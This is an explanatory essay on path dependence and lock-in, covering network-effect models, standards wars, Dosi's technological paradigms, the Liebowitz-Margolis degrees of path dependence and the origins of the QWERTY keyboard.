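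The first person to choose the rival would get $800 if everyone afterwards chose it too. The old standard would give that person $90 a year, worth $900, even if nobody chose it again. So the first arrival keeps to the old standard even if certain that everyone else would follow. Each later arrival does the same, because the old network has grown in the meantime. Yet anyone who arrived more than about three years after the launch would have gained from a change to the rival.

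Now suppose the rival gives 110 + *x* dollars a year instead. It is worth at least $1,100 to the first person who chooses it, even if nobody follows, and the old standard is worth at most $1,000, so everyone who arrives chooses the rival. The table compares moving to each rival with keeping the old standard.

| | Rival giving 10 + 7*x* | Rival giving 110 + *x* |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the 30,000 existing users | −$3 million | −$3 million |
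| Effect on everyone who arrives later | +$4 million | +$2 million |
| Total effect | +$1 million | −$1 million |
| What arriving users choose | The old standard | The rival |

Users may reject a new standard that would be worth adopting, because early adopters would pay for a network that mostly benefits later ones. This is called excess inertia. They may also adopt a standard that isn't worth the change, because newcomers ignore what existing users lose when the old network stops growing. This is called excess momentum. Caoui, in *Estimating the Costs of Standardization*, puts the loss from excess inertia in cinema's move from 35mm film to digital at 16 per cent of the surplus available on the best path.

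A rival giving 95 + *x* would fall between these cases. Buyers who expect others to stay with the old standard will choose it, because it is worth $1,000 to them if it keeps growing and the rival is worth $950 to someone who chooses it alone. Buyers who expect others to switch will choose the rival, because it is worth $1,050 if everyone follows and the old standard is worth $900 to its last buyer. Either expectation proves correct if everyone shares it.

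Farrell and Saloner also consider a market with no newcomers, where only existing users can switch. Two users share the old standard, and each gets a chance to switch at random moments, perhaps when a machine wears out. Suppose these chances come once a year on average, and the new standard is worth 1 a year to each user once both have it. Between the first switch and the second, the user who has switched loses 5 a year and the other loses 1. At the same 10 per cent discount rate, going first is worth about 4.5 and going second about 7.4. Either would go first if sure that the other never would, but both would rather go second, so both may let chances pass. Farrell and Saloner call this the penguin effect, after hungry penguins that wait at the water's edge for another to jump in and reveal whether there are predators. In this example the users do eventually switch, but later than they should.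 If the first user's loss were 12 a year, neither would ever go first, although the two together would still gain from switching.

The same reluctance can arise between two new standards. In early 1997, two groups of firms introduced 56K modems that performed equally well but were incompatible. A customer whose internet provider used the other type got only 33K. Sales were poor until the International Telecommunication Union issued a common standard in early 1998, then rose sharply. Rysman (2003), in *Adoption Delay in a Standards War*, attributes the delay partly to the internet providers. A provider that chose the less common standard faced less price competition, so providers split between the two, and customers waited to see which would win. The longer customers waited, the more reason providers had to stay split. In his model, this equilibrium exists only when competition is strong relative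 to the network effect, and he calculated it for selected parameter values rather than proving it in general.

### Announcements and temporary price cuts

So far we have assumed that prices are fixed and that the new standard comes as a surprise. A company that can control prices, or when users learn of the new standard, can influence which standard wins.

A product preannouncement gives people a reason to wait. Those who wait give the new product a network of users when it launches, and the old product stops growing sooner. Suppose a rival to the old standard in the example is useless until it has 2,000 users and then gives each of them $108 a year. If it appears without warning in year 30, its first buyer gets no benefit for two years, so the rival is worth at most $884 to that buyer. Being the old standard's last buyer is worth $900, so nobody chooses the rival.

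If the rival's maker announces it two years before launch, a person arriving in year 28 can wait for it. Waiting also means two years without any benefit, so it is again worth $884. But the old standard now has only 28,000 users, and being its last buyer is worth $880. If this person expects others to wait, waiting is the better choice, and its advantage is larger for those who arrive closer to the launch. The rival starts with 2,000 customers and wins, leaving users as a whole about $3 million worse off than if the old standard had continued.

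According to Lai, earlier writers had considered preannouncements harmless to competition because a firm stakes its reputation on them and customers make the final decision. The example shows that even a truthful announcement can do harm, since people who decide to wait ignore the effect on those they leave behind. A seller could also attract early buyers by cutting its price, but an announcement costs almost nothing.

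The owner of an old standard can use a temporary price cut to keep a rival out permanently. Suppose the rival gives each user $102 a year however many people use it, which makes it worth $1,020. In year 30 the old standard is worth at most $1,000, so without a price cut every new buyer would choose the rival. The owner could offer new buyers a discount of $120 and reduce it by $10 each year. This would keep them all, even those who expected everyone else to leave, and would cost about $500,000 in present value. By year 42 the old standard has 42,000 users and is worth $1,020 even to its last buyer. From then on, the owner can raise its price by $10 a year without losing buyers to the rival.

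The owner's discounted price may pass some legal tests for predatory pricing because it is not below average variable cost. Another test is whether the rival would find it costly to come back. In Lai's account, Farrell and Saloner object to this second test because the rival might be able to come back for free but have no customers left to win, since the installed base has grown.

Such tactics can raise or lower welfare. This discount prevents a bad change, because newcomers would soon have gained less from the flat $102 than from the old network if it had kept growing, and existing users would have lost as well. A discount used against the rival that gives 95 + 7*x* dollars a year could block a change that would have benefited users overall.

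### When does an owner help?

Economists call a company a standard's sponsor if it owns the standard and can set its price. A sponsor can pay early users to join and recover the money from later ones, as in the earlier example of discounts on technology B.

Suppose there are two equally large generations of buyers, and each late buyer values compatibility with the early generation at $80. Early buyers prefer standard A by $30 and late buyers prefer standard B by $50. If both standards are open and sold at cost, early buyers choose A. Late buyers then choose A too, because compatibility is worth more to them than their preference for B. If everyone had chosen B, each pair of one early and one late buyer would have been better off by $20 in total. Farrell and Klemperer call this "excess early power", because the preferences of early adopters count for more than those of later ones.

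If a company owns B, it can correct the mistake. Once early buyers have B, late buyers will pay up to $130 above cost for it: $80 for compatibility and $50 because they like it better. The company can therefore afford to give early buyers a discount of just over $30. Setting a low price at first to build a base of users is called penetration pricing. Late buyers pay for the discount, and may pay much more than it cost, so the better standard wins but not everyone shares in the gain.

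But penetration pricing can also help a worse standard win. Suppose that a company owns A while B is open, and that early buyers prefer B by $20 and late buyers by $50. Late buyers also value compatibility with early buyers at $80. Without penetration pricing, everyone would choose B. But the company can pay early buyers just over $20 to take A, and then charge late buyers up to $30, the $80 value of compatibility minus their $50 preference for B. It makes almost $10 on each pair of early and late buyers, while choosing A over B wastes $70. If another company owned B, it could outbid the owner of A for early buyers, because it could then earn up to $130 from each late buyer.

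Sponsorship therefore corrects early mistakes when the owner of the better standard can expect to profit from its later advantage and can offer some of that profit to early buyers. This process can fail because, as Clements (2005) notes in *Inefficient Standard Adoption*, each generation ignores the effects of its choice on past and future generations, and a firm that owns a standard usually cannot capture all of the future benefit. If B's owner in the first example could collect only $25 from each late buyer, perhaps because a patent was about to expire, it would not pay early buyers the $30 they require. B would lose even though its advantage to late buyers would be unchanged.

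A similar problem can arise when buyers expect an established product to win because it won before, whatever a rival offers. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, note that popularity also attracts buyers because information about popular brands is easier to find and because buyers may treat market share as a sign of quality. If buyers' expectations depend on past sales, the incumbent has little reason to improve its offer, and the challenger must spend more to overcome those expectations.

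Farrell and Klemperer accept that competition to become the standard can work as well as ordinary competition, and does in the simplest models, but they think it usually works less well in practice. Low initial prices followed by high ones mislead buyers about when to switch, and firms may waste their expected future profits on unproductive marketing. Established firms often profit from incompatibility even when it is inefficient. Farrell and Klemperer therefore conclude that firms probably choose incompatibility too often, and they favour public policies that encourage compatibility.

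## Why does research keep to the same lines?

The models so far cover how users choose among technologies or standards that already exist. Engineers and their employers make an earlier choice about which technologies to develop, and they often go on improving the same kind of technology for decades. In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, the Italian economist Giovanni Dosi (1982) offered an explanation for this persistence that economists of innovation still use.

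### Demand, science and Dosi's answer

Economists at the time had two main accounts of where new technology comes from. In the demand-pull account, customers' wants direct invention, because firms see from prices and sales where they can make money. In the technology-push account, scientists make discoveries and firms then look for uses for them.

Dosi thought that neither demand-pull nor technology-push theories could explain why inventions appear when they do and take the form they do. People want far more things than anyone invents, so wants alone don't determine what gets invented. Demand-pull theories also tended to treat innovation as a choice among techniques already available. Technology-push theories left out economics. Science opens up more possibilities than firms pursue, and costs, profits and government policy affect which ones they choose.

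He took his alternative from the philosophy of science. Thomas Kuhn had argued in 1962 that scientists in an established field share a paradigm, a set of model solutions that shows them what a good problem and a good answer look like. They spend most of their careers working out its details, which Kuhn called normal science, until results that don't fit cause a crisis and a new paradigm replaces the old one. Imre Lakatos similarly described research programmes whose rules steer scientists towards some questions (the positive heuristic) and away from others (the negative heuristic).

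Dosi defined a technological paradigm as a "'model' and a 'pattern' of solution of selected technological problems". The solutions draw on selected principles from natural science and on selected materials. A technological trajectory is the pattern of ordinary problem-solving within a paradigm, the counterpart of Kuhn's normal science. It consists of improvements in the trade-offs that the paradigm makes important. For example, an aircraft designer can usually gain speed by giving up range, which only moves along an existing trade-off. A new wing that gives more speed at the same range improves the trade-off itself, and a long run of such improvements is a trajectory.

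Engineers who share a paradigm also agree, mostly without discussing it, on what to ignore. Dosi called this an exclusion effect and wrote that engineers and their organisations become "blind" to other possibilities. This can happen without any stubbornness, because engineers learn the accepted principles as students, their laboratories own instruments for measuring the accepted variables, and a design with other strengths does badly on the tests that everyone uses.

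### How silicon won

Dosi's main example was the semiconductor industry. He identified a paradigm by four features, which the table gives for semiconductors.

| Feature | Semiconductors |
|---|---|
| Task | Amplifying and switching electrical signals |
| Material | Semiconductors, more specifically silicon |
| Physical properties used | The transistor effect and the field effect |
| Qualities that engineers trade off | Circuit density, speed, resistance to noise, frequency range, unit cost and others |

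The transistor, which Bell Telephone Laboratories demonstrated in 1947, did the same task as the vacuum tube, which controlled a stream of electrons between metal parts in a glass bulb. Improvements to the tube stayed within the old paradigm, but the transistor belonged to a new one because it used different materials and physics, even though it performed poorly at first.

In Dosi's account, one paradigm is selected over others at every stage from research to production, on broad criteria such as feasibility and whether it will sell at a profit. Science limits what is possible, and then public agencies and the organisations that link research to commercial use narrow the options according to their own interests. Firms try out technologies, many of which fail, and the needs of the first customers determine which of the rest succeed. In *Sobre los paradigmas tecnológicos de G. Dosi*, a study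 of Dosi's debt to Kuhn, García Farjat points out that Dosi thought it important to ask why one paradigm prevails over its rivals but never examined the question in much depth.

All of these influences appear in the history of the chip, though not in a neat order. AT&T, which held a government-sanctioned telephone monopoly, paid for the research at Bell Labs. The first transistors used germanium, and Texas Instruments began selling silicon ones in 1954. By the late 1950s, circuits had so many separate components that engineers could not keep them all reliable. American military agencies paid for several possible solutions, but not for the integrated circuit, which puts all the components on one piece of silicon. The military nevertheless helped to establish the integrated circuit by becoming its main early customer, and even in 1965 government purchases far exceeded commercial ones.

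The integrated circuit changed what counted as progress. Firms had been improving individual transistors, and now they could also fit more of them on a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number would keep growing exponentially, a prediction later called Moore's law. To sustain that growth, manufacturers needed a different transistor, the MOSFET. It was much slower than the existing type but simpler to make and easier to pack closely together. Its first buyers made electronic watches and calculators, which didn't need speed. Memory chips followed in 1970 and the microprocessor in 1971, and both benefited directly from greater density. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed that shrinking a MOSFET and lowering its voltage made circuits denser, faster and less power-hungry. By the mid-1990s, more than 95 per cent of integrated circuits sold were CMOS, an energy-saving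 kind of MOSFET circuit.

Dosi, Orsenigo and Sylos Labini (2002), in *Technology and the Economy*, call Moore's law the most famous example of a trajectory. The law may have been partly self-fulfilling. The industry published roadmaps with targets for future chips. Equipment makers could plan their next machines around these targets, which helped chip makers meet them.

Even here, research within one paradigm took more than one direction. Makers of large mainframe computers kept the older and faster bipolar transistor until the early 1990s and improved their machines mainly through circuit design and packaging. IBM's 3090 of 1985 had less dense circuits than its 3081 of 1980. Both machines used silicon integrated circuits, but their designers had goals other than density.

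The paradigm has also proved hard to leave. Experts began to warn of limits to miniaturisation in the 1960s and were wrong for decades, but in the early 2000s the properties of the materials began to slow progress. Replacing the MOSFET, particularly with a device in a material other than silicon, would make skills obsolete throughout the industry, from equipment makers to programmers. When progress slowed, firms had already moved much of their basic research out of their own laboratories, so industry leaders had to create a separate body, the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative, to fund university research into a replacement.

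### Natural trajectories

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter had described a similar pattern in 1977. They used the term "natural trajectories" for directions of improvement that seem to have a logic of their own. Engineers follow these directions because they share beliefs about what is feasible or worth attempting. Nelson and Winter gave the example of the Douglas DC-3, a 1930s American airliner with a metal body, low wings and piston engines, which set such beliefs among aircraft designers. For more than two decades afterwards, designers mainly found better ways to exploit its potential.

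Jet engines eventually ended this. The historian Edward Constant found that the scientific case for them came from people outside the aircraft-engine industry, who had reason to expect propellers and piston engines to perform badly at speeds aircraft had not yet reached. Constant called this a "presumptive anomaly". In Kuhn's account, scientists usually lose faith in a paradigm after it has failed to explain something. The DC-3's successors, by contrast, were still improving when the case against them appeared. Established firms later dominated the jet engine market, partly because governments paid for research.

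### Why a dropped line is hard to resume

Nelson and Winter's trajectories might last because they produce good results, but Dosi and his co-authors use the way people learn to explain why engineers would stay on one even when a better line exists. *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development* (Cimoli and Dosi, 1995) describes technological learning as local, because engineers mostly explore techniques close to those they already use, and cumulative, because each advance builds on earlier ones.

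An engineer can rarely look up an abandoned technique and carry on from where others stopped. Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, explain why. Copying information costs almost nothing, but much technological knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it without being able to put it all into words. It stays with the people and teams who do the work. Cimoli and Dosi compare it to cooking, where two people following the same recipe can produce very different meals. They suggest that a less advanced firm might still lag behind the leader even with all the leader's blueprints and equipment.

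Theory seldom predicts how a device will perform in use. Dosi and Nelson quote the innovation scholar Keith Pavitt, who argued that this is why firms must build and test prototypes at great expense. So a firm usually can't judge an abandoned line of research on paper and has to resume the work to find out whether it is worth pursuing.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the obstacle can be. Suppose two lines of research, A and B, both start with a performance of 100. Work on A improves it by 7 per cent a year, and work on B would improve it by 10 per cent, but nobody knows this in advance. Engineers choose A. After ten years A has reached 197, while B, which would have reached 259, is still at 100. A firm that now switched to B would have a worse product than its current one for about seven years. If its rivals kept improving A, it would need more than 24 years to catch up with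 them. If the people who understood B had retired and the firm could only restart B at 80, it would need more than nine years just to match A's current performance.

Since nobody has observed B's rate of improvement, an investor can't tell this case from one in which B improves at 5 per cent and never catches up. Most neglected lines of research are presumably neglected for good reason, which makes the exceptions hard to find.

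### Options that nobody develops

In Arthur's model, both technologies are on sale and adopters know the current returns from each. In Dosi's account, engineers may abandon a line of research, or never start it, before there is anything for a customer to buy. A firm can get stuck this way even if its customers don't care what anybody else uses, because it is limited by what its engineers know how to do.

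When users keep an inferior product, somebody can in principle test it against the better one, but if nobody has built the better one, there are only estimates of what it might have become, often from people who wanted to build it. It's therefore easy to claim that a better technology was missed, and almost impossible to refute the claim. Reactor designs lie somewhere in between, since engineers built several kinds but developed some much more than others.

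The remedies differ too. A large enough subsidy can persuade users to adopt an existing standard. If the technology doesn't exist yet, subsidizing users won't produce it, so someone has to fund research whose value is unknown and keep funding it through the years when the established technology is still ahead.

The two processes can also strengthen each other. If adoption prompts discoveries, as in Arthur's variant, popular technologies will attract more research and pull further ahead of rivals that engineers have little reason to study.

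### What patents show

In textbook economics, firms choose from a range of techniques and switch between them as prices change, for example by using more machines when wages rise. Cimoli and Dosi think that firms usually have very few techniques worth choosing from. If the best technique makes a product with 2 hours of labour and 3 units of energy, and the next best needs 3 hours and 4 units, the first is cheaper whatever happens to wages and energy prices. A price change can alter what engineers look for next, but Cimoli and Dosi expect the search to stay within fairly narrow paths. They make an exception for lasting changes in prices or demand, which can irreversibly affect the choice between paradigms where an alternative already exists.

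In a 2016 study of car patents, Philippe Aghion and four co-authors tested how fuel prices and past research influence innovation. They compared "clean" patents, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, with "dirty" patents for the internal combustion engine, using data on firms and individual inventors from 80 countries over several decades. Fuel taxes differ between countries, and firms depend on different national markets, so the authors could estimate how firms responded to different fuel prices. They also counted each firm's earlier patents of both kinds, and those of other inventors in the places where its researchers worked.

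A 10 per cent higher fuel price was associated with about 10 per cent more clean patents and with fewer dirty ones. But firms that had patented more dirty technology in the past went on to patent more of it, as did firms surrounded by dirty research. Clean research reinforced itself in the same way. The estimates control for lasting differences between firms, since a company that has always been good at engines would patent engines every year even if its past research had no effect.

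This is evidence against any theory in which engineers ignore prices, and it fits the exception that Cimoli and Dosi make, because electric and hybrid cars already existed as alternatives. It also suggests that changing direction gets harder with delay, because each year of research on engines adds to the stock of knowledge that clean research has to overtake. But patent counts are a poor measure of how good the resulting cars were, so they can't show that the earlier concentration on engines left society worse off.

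The economist Arianna Martinelli used patents to trace a technological trajectory and see when it changed. Her paper *An emerging paradigm or just another trajectory?* studies the telephone exchange switch, which went through seven generations. She collected 6,214 American patents from 1924 to 2003 and treated each citation as a flow of knowledge from the older patent to the newer one.

A citation that connects many earlier patents to many later ones carries more weight. One measure multiplies the number of patents upstream of a citation by the number downstream, so a citation with three upstream and six downstream scores 18. The method starts from the patents that cite no others in the sample and follows the highest-scoring citation at each step until it reaches a patent that no other cites. The route with the highest total score represents the main flow of knowledge. Martinelli repeated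 this for different periods, then read the patents on the main routes to see what problems the engineers were trying to solve and how. She checked her interpretation with engineers who had worked in the industry at the time.

She found that the same problem-solving methods could carry on from one generation of switches to the next, so a new product didn't necessarily mean a new paradigm. A new paradigm did emerge in the mid-1990s. The result supports Dosi's distinction between progress within a paradigm and a change of paradigm. But it depends on her interpretation of the patents and on which ones she chose, because the method ignores citations to anything outside the sample. The method also traces only the route that engineers took, so it can't show whether they passed over a better one.

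### How useful is the idea of a paradigm?

Some of the criticism concerns Dosi's use of Kuhn. García Farjat accepts that both theories describe long steady periods with occasional breaks, but finds that Dosi paid little attention to anomalies and crises, which are central to Kuhn's explanation. The engineers in Dosi's theory also seem to have only one paradigm at a time. Dosi himself warned that the parallel between science and technology might be tenuous, according to the STEPS Centre's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, a short summary of his paper.

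The economic argument can hold even if the analogy with Kuhn is weak. It depends on learning being local and cumulative and on engineers sharing ideas about which problems matter, and neither claim requires Kuhn to be right about science. Cimoli and Dosi say the names aren't so important, since terms such as "regime", "guidepost" and "dominant design" refer to much the same facts. For readers who want to keep the link to Kuhn, *Technological Paradigms and the Measurement of Innovation* proposes a formal definition consistent with his view that progress comes through abrupt changes of paradigm.

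A more serious worry is that people recognise paradigms only afterwards. Dosi offered no model that could predict which paradigm would emerge, and it isn't always clear where one ends. The change from germanium to silicon might count as a new paradigm or as a step within the old one, depending on how broadly we define the material. If a historian can wait to see what happened before deciding whether a change was a new paradigm, the theory explains very little.

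The history of semiconductors partly answers this criticism. Moore described the trajectory in 1965, when the MOSFET was new and slow and the products that would need dense chips did not exist, and the industry followed it for decades. But experts who tried to predict when it would end were repeatedly wrong. So it seems possible, at least in this industry, to predict the direction of research within an established paradigm, but much harder to predict when the paradigm will end or what will replace it.

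Not all fields show such a clear pattern. Bipolar and analogue chips did not follow Moore's law, although both belonged to the silicon paradigm. Cimoli and Dosi admitted in 1995 that the evidence for their theory of production was scattered, and Dosi and colleagues treat how robust trajectories are as an empirical question. García Farjat quotes the management scholar David Teece, who thinks that paradigms describe most innovation well but warns managers not to take them as advice, because a firm sometimes needs to work outside the established one.

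### AI and established scientific frameworks

Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, applies similar reasoning to science as a whole. He compares scientists to a procedure that always takes the steepest step downhill and so may stop in a shallow valley when a deeper one lies beyond the next ridge. In his terms, science is stuck when no small change to the current framework would improve it much, but a very different framework would explain more or make predictions easier. Training, mathematical notation, funding and peer review all help keep scientists in the current framework.

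Mabrok worries that AI could make this worse, because researchers mostly use it to get faster results from existing methods, such as fluid simulations based on the standard equations. Each gain makes those methods more productive and so harder to give up. He asserts that the overwhelming majority of AI research for science is of this kind, but he gives no count.

He also lists five reasons why AI might help instead. The texts used to train AI systems include abandoned theories, which a system could match to current problems. Those texts also record the failures of current theories. AI systems have no careers or years of specialised training to protect. They can manipulate formal structures without a mathematician's habits of thought, and researchers could ask them to develop a science from different starting points. The point about careers is sound, but a system trained on scientists' writing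 may well learn which ideas scientists dismiss.

Whether AI raises the barrier to switching depends on whether it helps established lines more than neglected ones, as the example of lines A and B shows. Suppose AI doubles the rate at which engineers improve A, from 7 to 14 per cent a year, and does nothing for B. After ten years A stands at 371, and a firm that changed to B would need almost fourteen years to reach that level, compared with seven without AI. If AI also doubles B's rate, from 10 to 20 per cent, the wait is still about seven years. AI seems likely to help established lines more where it learns from published work and data, because those lines have far more of both.

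## When is a locked-in outcome a mistake?

Lock-in alone doesn't show that anyone made a mistake, and economists disagree about what else is needed to show it. Liebowitz and Margolis proposed the best-known test in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), which divides path dependence into three degrees. They thought other economists had good evidence for harmless kinds of path dependence but wrongly treated it as evidence for a harmful kind.

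### One choice, three degrees

Suppose 100 firms need a common system for exchanging orders, and they choose system A over system B, which costs the same. Each firm buys equipment and trains its staff. Moving everyone to B would now cost $300,000, made up of $2,500 per firm for new equipment and training plus $50,000 for organising the move. Whether the firms made a mistake depends on how much better B is and on what they knew.

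| Extra value of B to all the firms | Cost of switching now | What the firms knew when they chose A | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $300,000 | A and B were equally good | First |
| $200,000 | $300,000 | Nothing that favoured B | Second |
| $200,000 | $300,000 | B was better | Third (avoidable at the time) |
| $400,000 | $300,000 | Nothing that favoured B, but they know now | Third (remediable now) |

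In the first-degree case, the firms would have to pay to leave A, but they have lost nothing by choosing it. Liebowitz and Margolis compare this to someone who starts parting their hair on the left on a whim and does so for life.

In the second-degree case, the firms would have been $200,000 better off with B, but they could not have known this, and switching now would cost more than it gained. Liebowitz and Margolis call such outcomes regrettable but not inefficient in any meaningful sense. Spain's railways may be a real example. Puffert writes in *Path Dependence* that their unusual gauge has become more of a burden as Spain has joined the wider European economy, but conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion.

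Third-degree path dependence covers two situations. The firms may have chosen A even though information showing that B was better existed, perhaps because each preferred B but didn't know that the others did too. Or they may have chosen A in good faith, learned since that B is worth $400,000 more, and still not switched. The second situation is a remediable error, an inferior outcome that could be changed for a gain larger than the cost of changing it. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in their encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, note that whether a remedy is still possible matters for policy, since nobody can act on a lost opportunity.

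The line between the second and third degrees is less clear when the firms could have paid to find out more. Suppose they had thought A and B equally likely to be better by $400,000, and a $50,000 trial would have shown which was better. Without the trial, they would choose wrongly half the time and later pay $300,000 to switch, so the trial would save them $150,000 on average. But each firm's share of that saving is only $1,500, so no firm would pay for the trial alone. The economist Robin Cowan modelled a similar problem in 1991, in which people learn a technology's merits only by using it. Liebowitz and Margolis count his case as third-degree, because a planner who considered everyone's interests would experiment more.

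### Why avoidable errors should be rare

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only third-degree path dependence is a market failure. The other two degrees arise because equipment lasts a long time and people can't see the future, and standard economics already allows for both.

They also expect third-degree cases to be rare, because somebody has a reason to correct any error worth correcting. In the last row of the table, a company that owned B could pay the $300,000 cost of the switch and then charge each firm up to $4,000 more than it pays for A. The extra charge would bring in up to $400,000, for a profit of up to $100,000.

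The same incentive can also prevent the error, since an owner of B could pay early adopters to choose it, as in the earlier example with one type of adopter. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that this works even if A has an owner too, because B creates more total value. B's owner can therefore offer adopters more, and can win even if it captures a somewhat smaller share of the value than A's owner does.

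They add that if each user's payoff depends on the final number of users, and everyone knows this number will be large, everyone can simply choose B. But everyone choosing A would also be a Nash equilibrium, so users need to expect one another to choose B, not just know that it is better.

Three conditions have to hold before the market can correct an error. Somebody must know that B is better, or be able to find out cheaply. Somebody must be able to own or finance B. That owner or backer must also be able to collect enough of the gain. In the example, the owner pays for the switch in advance and has to recover at least $3,000 of each firm's $4,000 gain. It could not do so if competitors soon copied B and forced its price down.

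If nobody owns B, the users must coordinate. Each firm would gain $1,500 from a joint move, before subtracting the $50,000 cost of organising it. No single firm would pay that, and each would prefer that the others paid. A company that owned 40 of the 100 firms would pay it, because its own gain would be $60,000. Some users are large enough to benefit from switching alone. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that a company with many typists could have profited from a much better keyboard whatever other companies did.

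They concede that their argument is weaker outside markets. Nobody can own a better law and sell it. People who would gain from replacing a despot can't write an enforceable contract to pay him to leave. Working practices probably lie somewhere in between, since a firm can usually change its own practices but can't charge other firms for copying them.

### Britain's coal wagons

Small coal wagons survived on British railways until the middle of the twentieth century, and Puffert thinks they may be a real case of third-degree path dependence. Collieries owned many of the wagons, and the law required the railways either to carry them at set rates, however old they were, or to pay their owners high compensation. Puffert cites Scott's finding that larger, modern wagons owned by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent, with a return to society of about 24 per cent on the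 investment.

The railways knew of the problem but couldn't collect enough of this gain. They would have saved little until they had replaced a large share of the wagons, and because of the compensation, scrapping the old ones cost the railways more than it cost society. The change came after the Second World War, when the railways and the collieries passed into public ownership.

Another researcher, Van Vleck, had defended the small wagons because they allowed small deliveries and so saved on road haulage. Scott found that few coal users benefited from this. Liebowitz and Margolis, writing before Scott's work appeared, found Van Vleck's case convincing. Even if Scott is right, the wagons are a third-degree case only if the gains from changing the law and the ownership would have exceeded the cost of doing so, which Scott did not estimate.

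### David's reply

David objects that the three degrees judge how good an outcome is, whereas path dependence is a property of a process. A firm can regret buying a bad machine without any path dependence in David's sense, because the mistake may have no further effect once the machine wears out.

He also argues that the strictest version of the third degree covers hardly any cases. If everyone knows they would gain from moving, even after paying every cost of arranging it, rational people would already have moved. Such situations would be "as scarce as hens' teeth", he writes, so their rarity is weak evidence of how much history matters.

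The classification in this example depends on how costs are counted. If organising the move cost $200,000 instead of $50,000, the total cost would be $450,000, which is more than the $400,000 gain. The remediable error would then become a second-degree case, although B would be as good as before and the firms would only be worse at coordinating. Under this test, the harder it is for users to act together, the less likely their situation is to count as a mistake.

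Liebowitz and Margolis would answer that organising is a real cost, and that users shouldn't spend $450,000 to gain $400,000. That is good advice for someone deciding whether to switch today, but it doesn't settle whether the original choice was costly. David points out that the cost of escaping a bad outcome may have been avoidable. With the original figures, firms that switch to B end up $100,000 better off than if they had stayed with A, but $300,000 worse off than if they had chosen B at the start. He thinks much of what people call progress is repair of this kind, such as preparing old software for the year 2000.

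David did claim inefficiency, as his critics say. In his 1985 article on the keyboard, he wrote that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". Puffert regards this as a minor part of David's argument, which was mainly that history had mattered. He adds that most of the cases David, Arthur and others cite involve people who couldn't foresee the consequences of their choices, which makes the cases second-degree at most. Puffert thinks such losses can still be large enough to deserve attention.

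David would have governments delay commitments until people know more about the options, rather than pick winners. In the trial example, waiting would be worthwhile if it revealed which system was better and cost the firms less than $150,000. Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, objects that officials would have to know how much they would learn by waiting, and that firms would find it profitable to arrange any worthwhile delay themselves. The second objection assumes that the firms can coordinate, which is often the problem. The first is harder to answer, and David accepts that the right length of delay depends on how quickly new information is likely to arrive.

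### Who has to prove what?

Neither side can rerun history, so when the evidence is poor, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Liebowitz and Margolis put it on anyone who alleges a market failure. That person would have to describe a workable arrangement for the particular case whose benefits exceed all its costs, including administration, and not just show that a better outcome was possible in theory. David, in a 1999 paper that Lewin quotes, puts the burden on "those who say that everything has turned out for the best".

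Lewin compares this to choosing a null hypothesis, the claim that a statistician keeps until the evidence refutes it. Evidence about what might have happened is usually weak, so whichever claim is chosen as the null hypothesis tends to survive. He sides with Liebowitz and Margolis because government intervention restricts people's freedom, and he thinks its advocates should have to prove their case, as a prosecutor does.

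That is a reason to be cautious about compulsion, but not for a historian to presume that an outcome was efficient. Lewin himself stresses that failing to prove an inefficiency does not prove that there was none.

Someone deciding whether to switch can sometimes weigh the odds instead of relying on either presumption. Suppose B is either $400,000 better than A or no better, and switching costs $300,000. Switching pays on average only if the chance that B is better exceeds 75 per cent. The evidence has to be stronger when a mistaken switch would cost more.

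### A checklist for judging a case

1. Was the rival better for users at the time? The comparison should cover price and everything that users cared about, not just engineering quality. Buyers of video recorders, for example, may have cared more about playing time than about the picture.

2. Did anyone know this? It matters what people knew while changing course was still cheap, and whether a trial would have told them more for less than it was likely to save. If nobody could have known, there may have been a loss, but it wasn't an avoidable one.

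3. Would the rival have improved with equal use? Liebowitz and Margolis think such claims impossible to prove or refute, but that is too strong if people developed the rival further in another country or for a specialised use. Where there is no such evidence, the answer is "unknown", which is not the same as "no".

4. Would the switch have repaid its cost? The gain should include all users over the years that remained, and the cost should include equipment, retraining and organising the move. The answer also needs a date, because a growing installed base makes switching more expensive. If the switch would still repay its cost today, the outcome is a remediable error. If it wouldn't, the original choice may still have been avoidable.

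## Did an inferior keyboard win?

David introduced many economists to path dependence through QWERTY, the standard keyboard layout, and Liebowitz and Margolis built much of their criticism on the same example. It could be true that QWERTY suited the typewriters of the 1870s, that it is slower than another layout today, and that it is still not worth replacing. Each of these claims needs different evidence, but people on both sides have used evidence about one to settle another.

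### How QWERTY spread

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. In his machine, metal bars carrying the letters swung up and struck the paper from below, out of the typist's sight. If a bar jammed near the printing point, every later keystroke printed the same letter, and the typist found out only on lifting the carriage. According to David, Sholes spent six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard by trial and error to reduce these jams. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873, and its mechanics made the last few changes.

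Early sales gave little sign that QWERTY would become the standard. The machine cost $125, and David thinks the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. Some rival designs avoided jams by putting the type on a wheel or cylinder, so their makers could arrange the keys as they liked. Two successful machines, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, used the "Ideal" keyboard, which had DHIATENSOR in the home row, where the fingers rest. Those ten letters can spell more than 70 per cent of English words.

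In David's account, QWERTY won because of touch typing. Typists began to work from memory in the late 1880s, and they learned on QWERTY Remingtons. Offices bought the typewriters but rarely paid for training, because a typist could take the skill to another employer, so the choice of layout fell to typists. Typists and offices then reinforced each other's choice of QWERTY, and typing schools helped by teaching the layout that students asked for. Manufacturers, unlike typists, could by then switch layouts cheaply, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY as an alternative to the Ideal layout.

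Popular versions of the story add a lucky accident. In Cincinnati on 25 July 1888, a court stenographer named Frank McGurrin, supposedly the only touch typist at the time, beat Louis Taub, who hunted for each key on a rival machine, the Caligraph. McGurrin happened to use a Remington, and his victory is said to have convinced the public that QWERTY was faster. But the two men used different typing methods as well as different keyboards.

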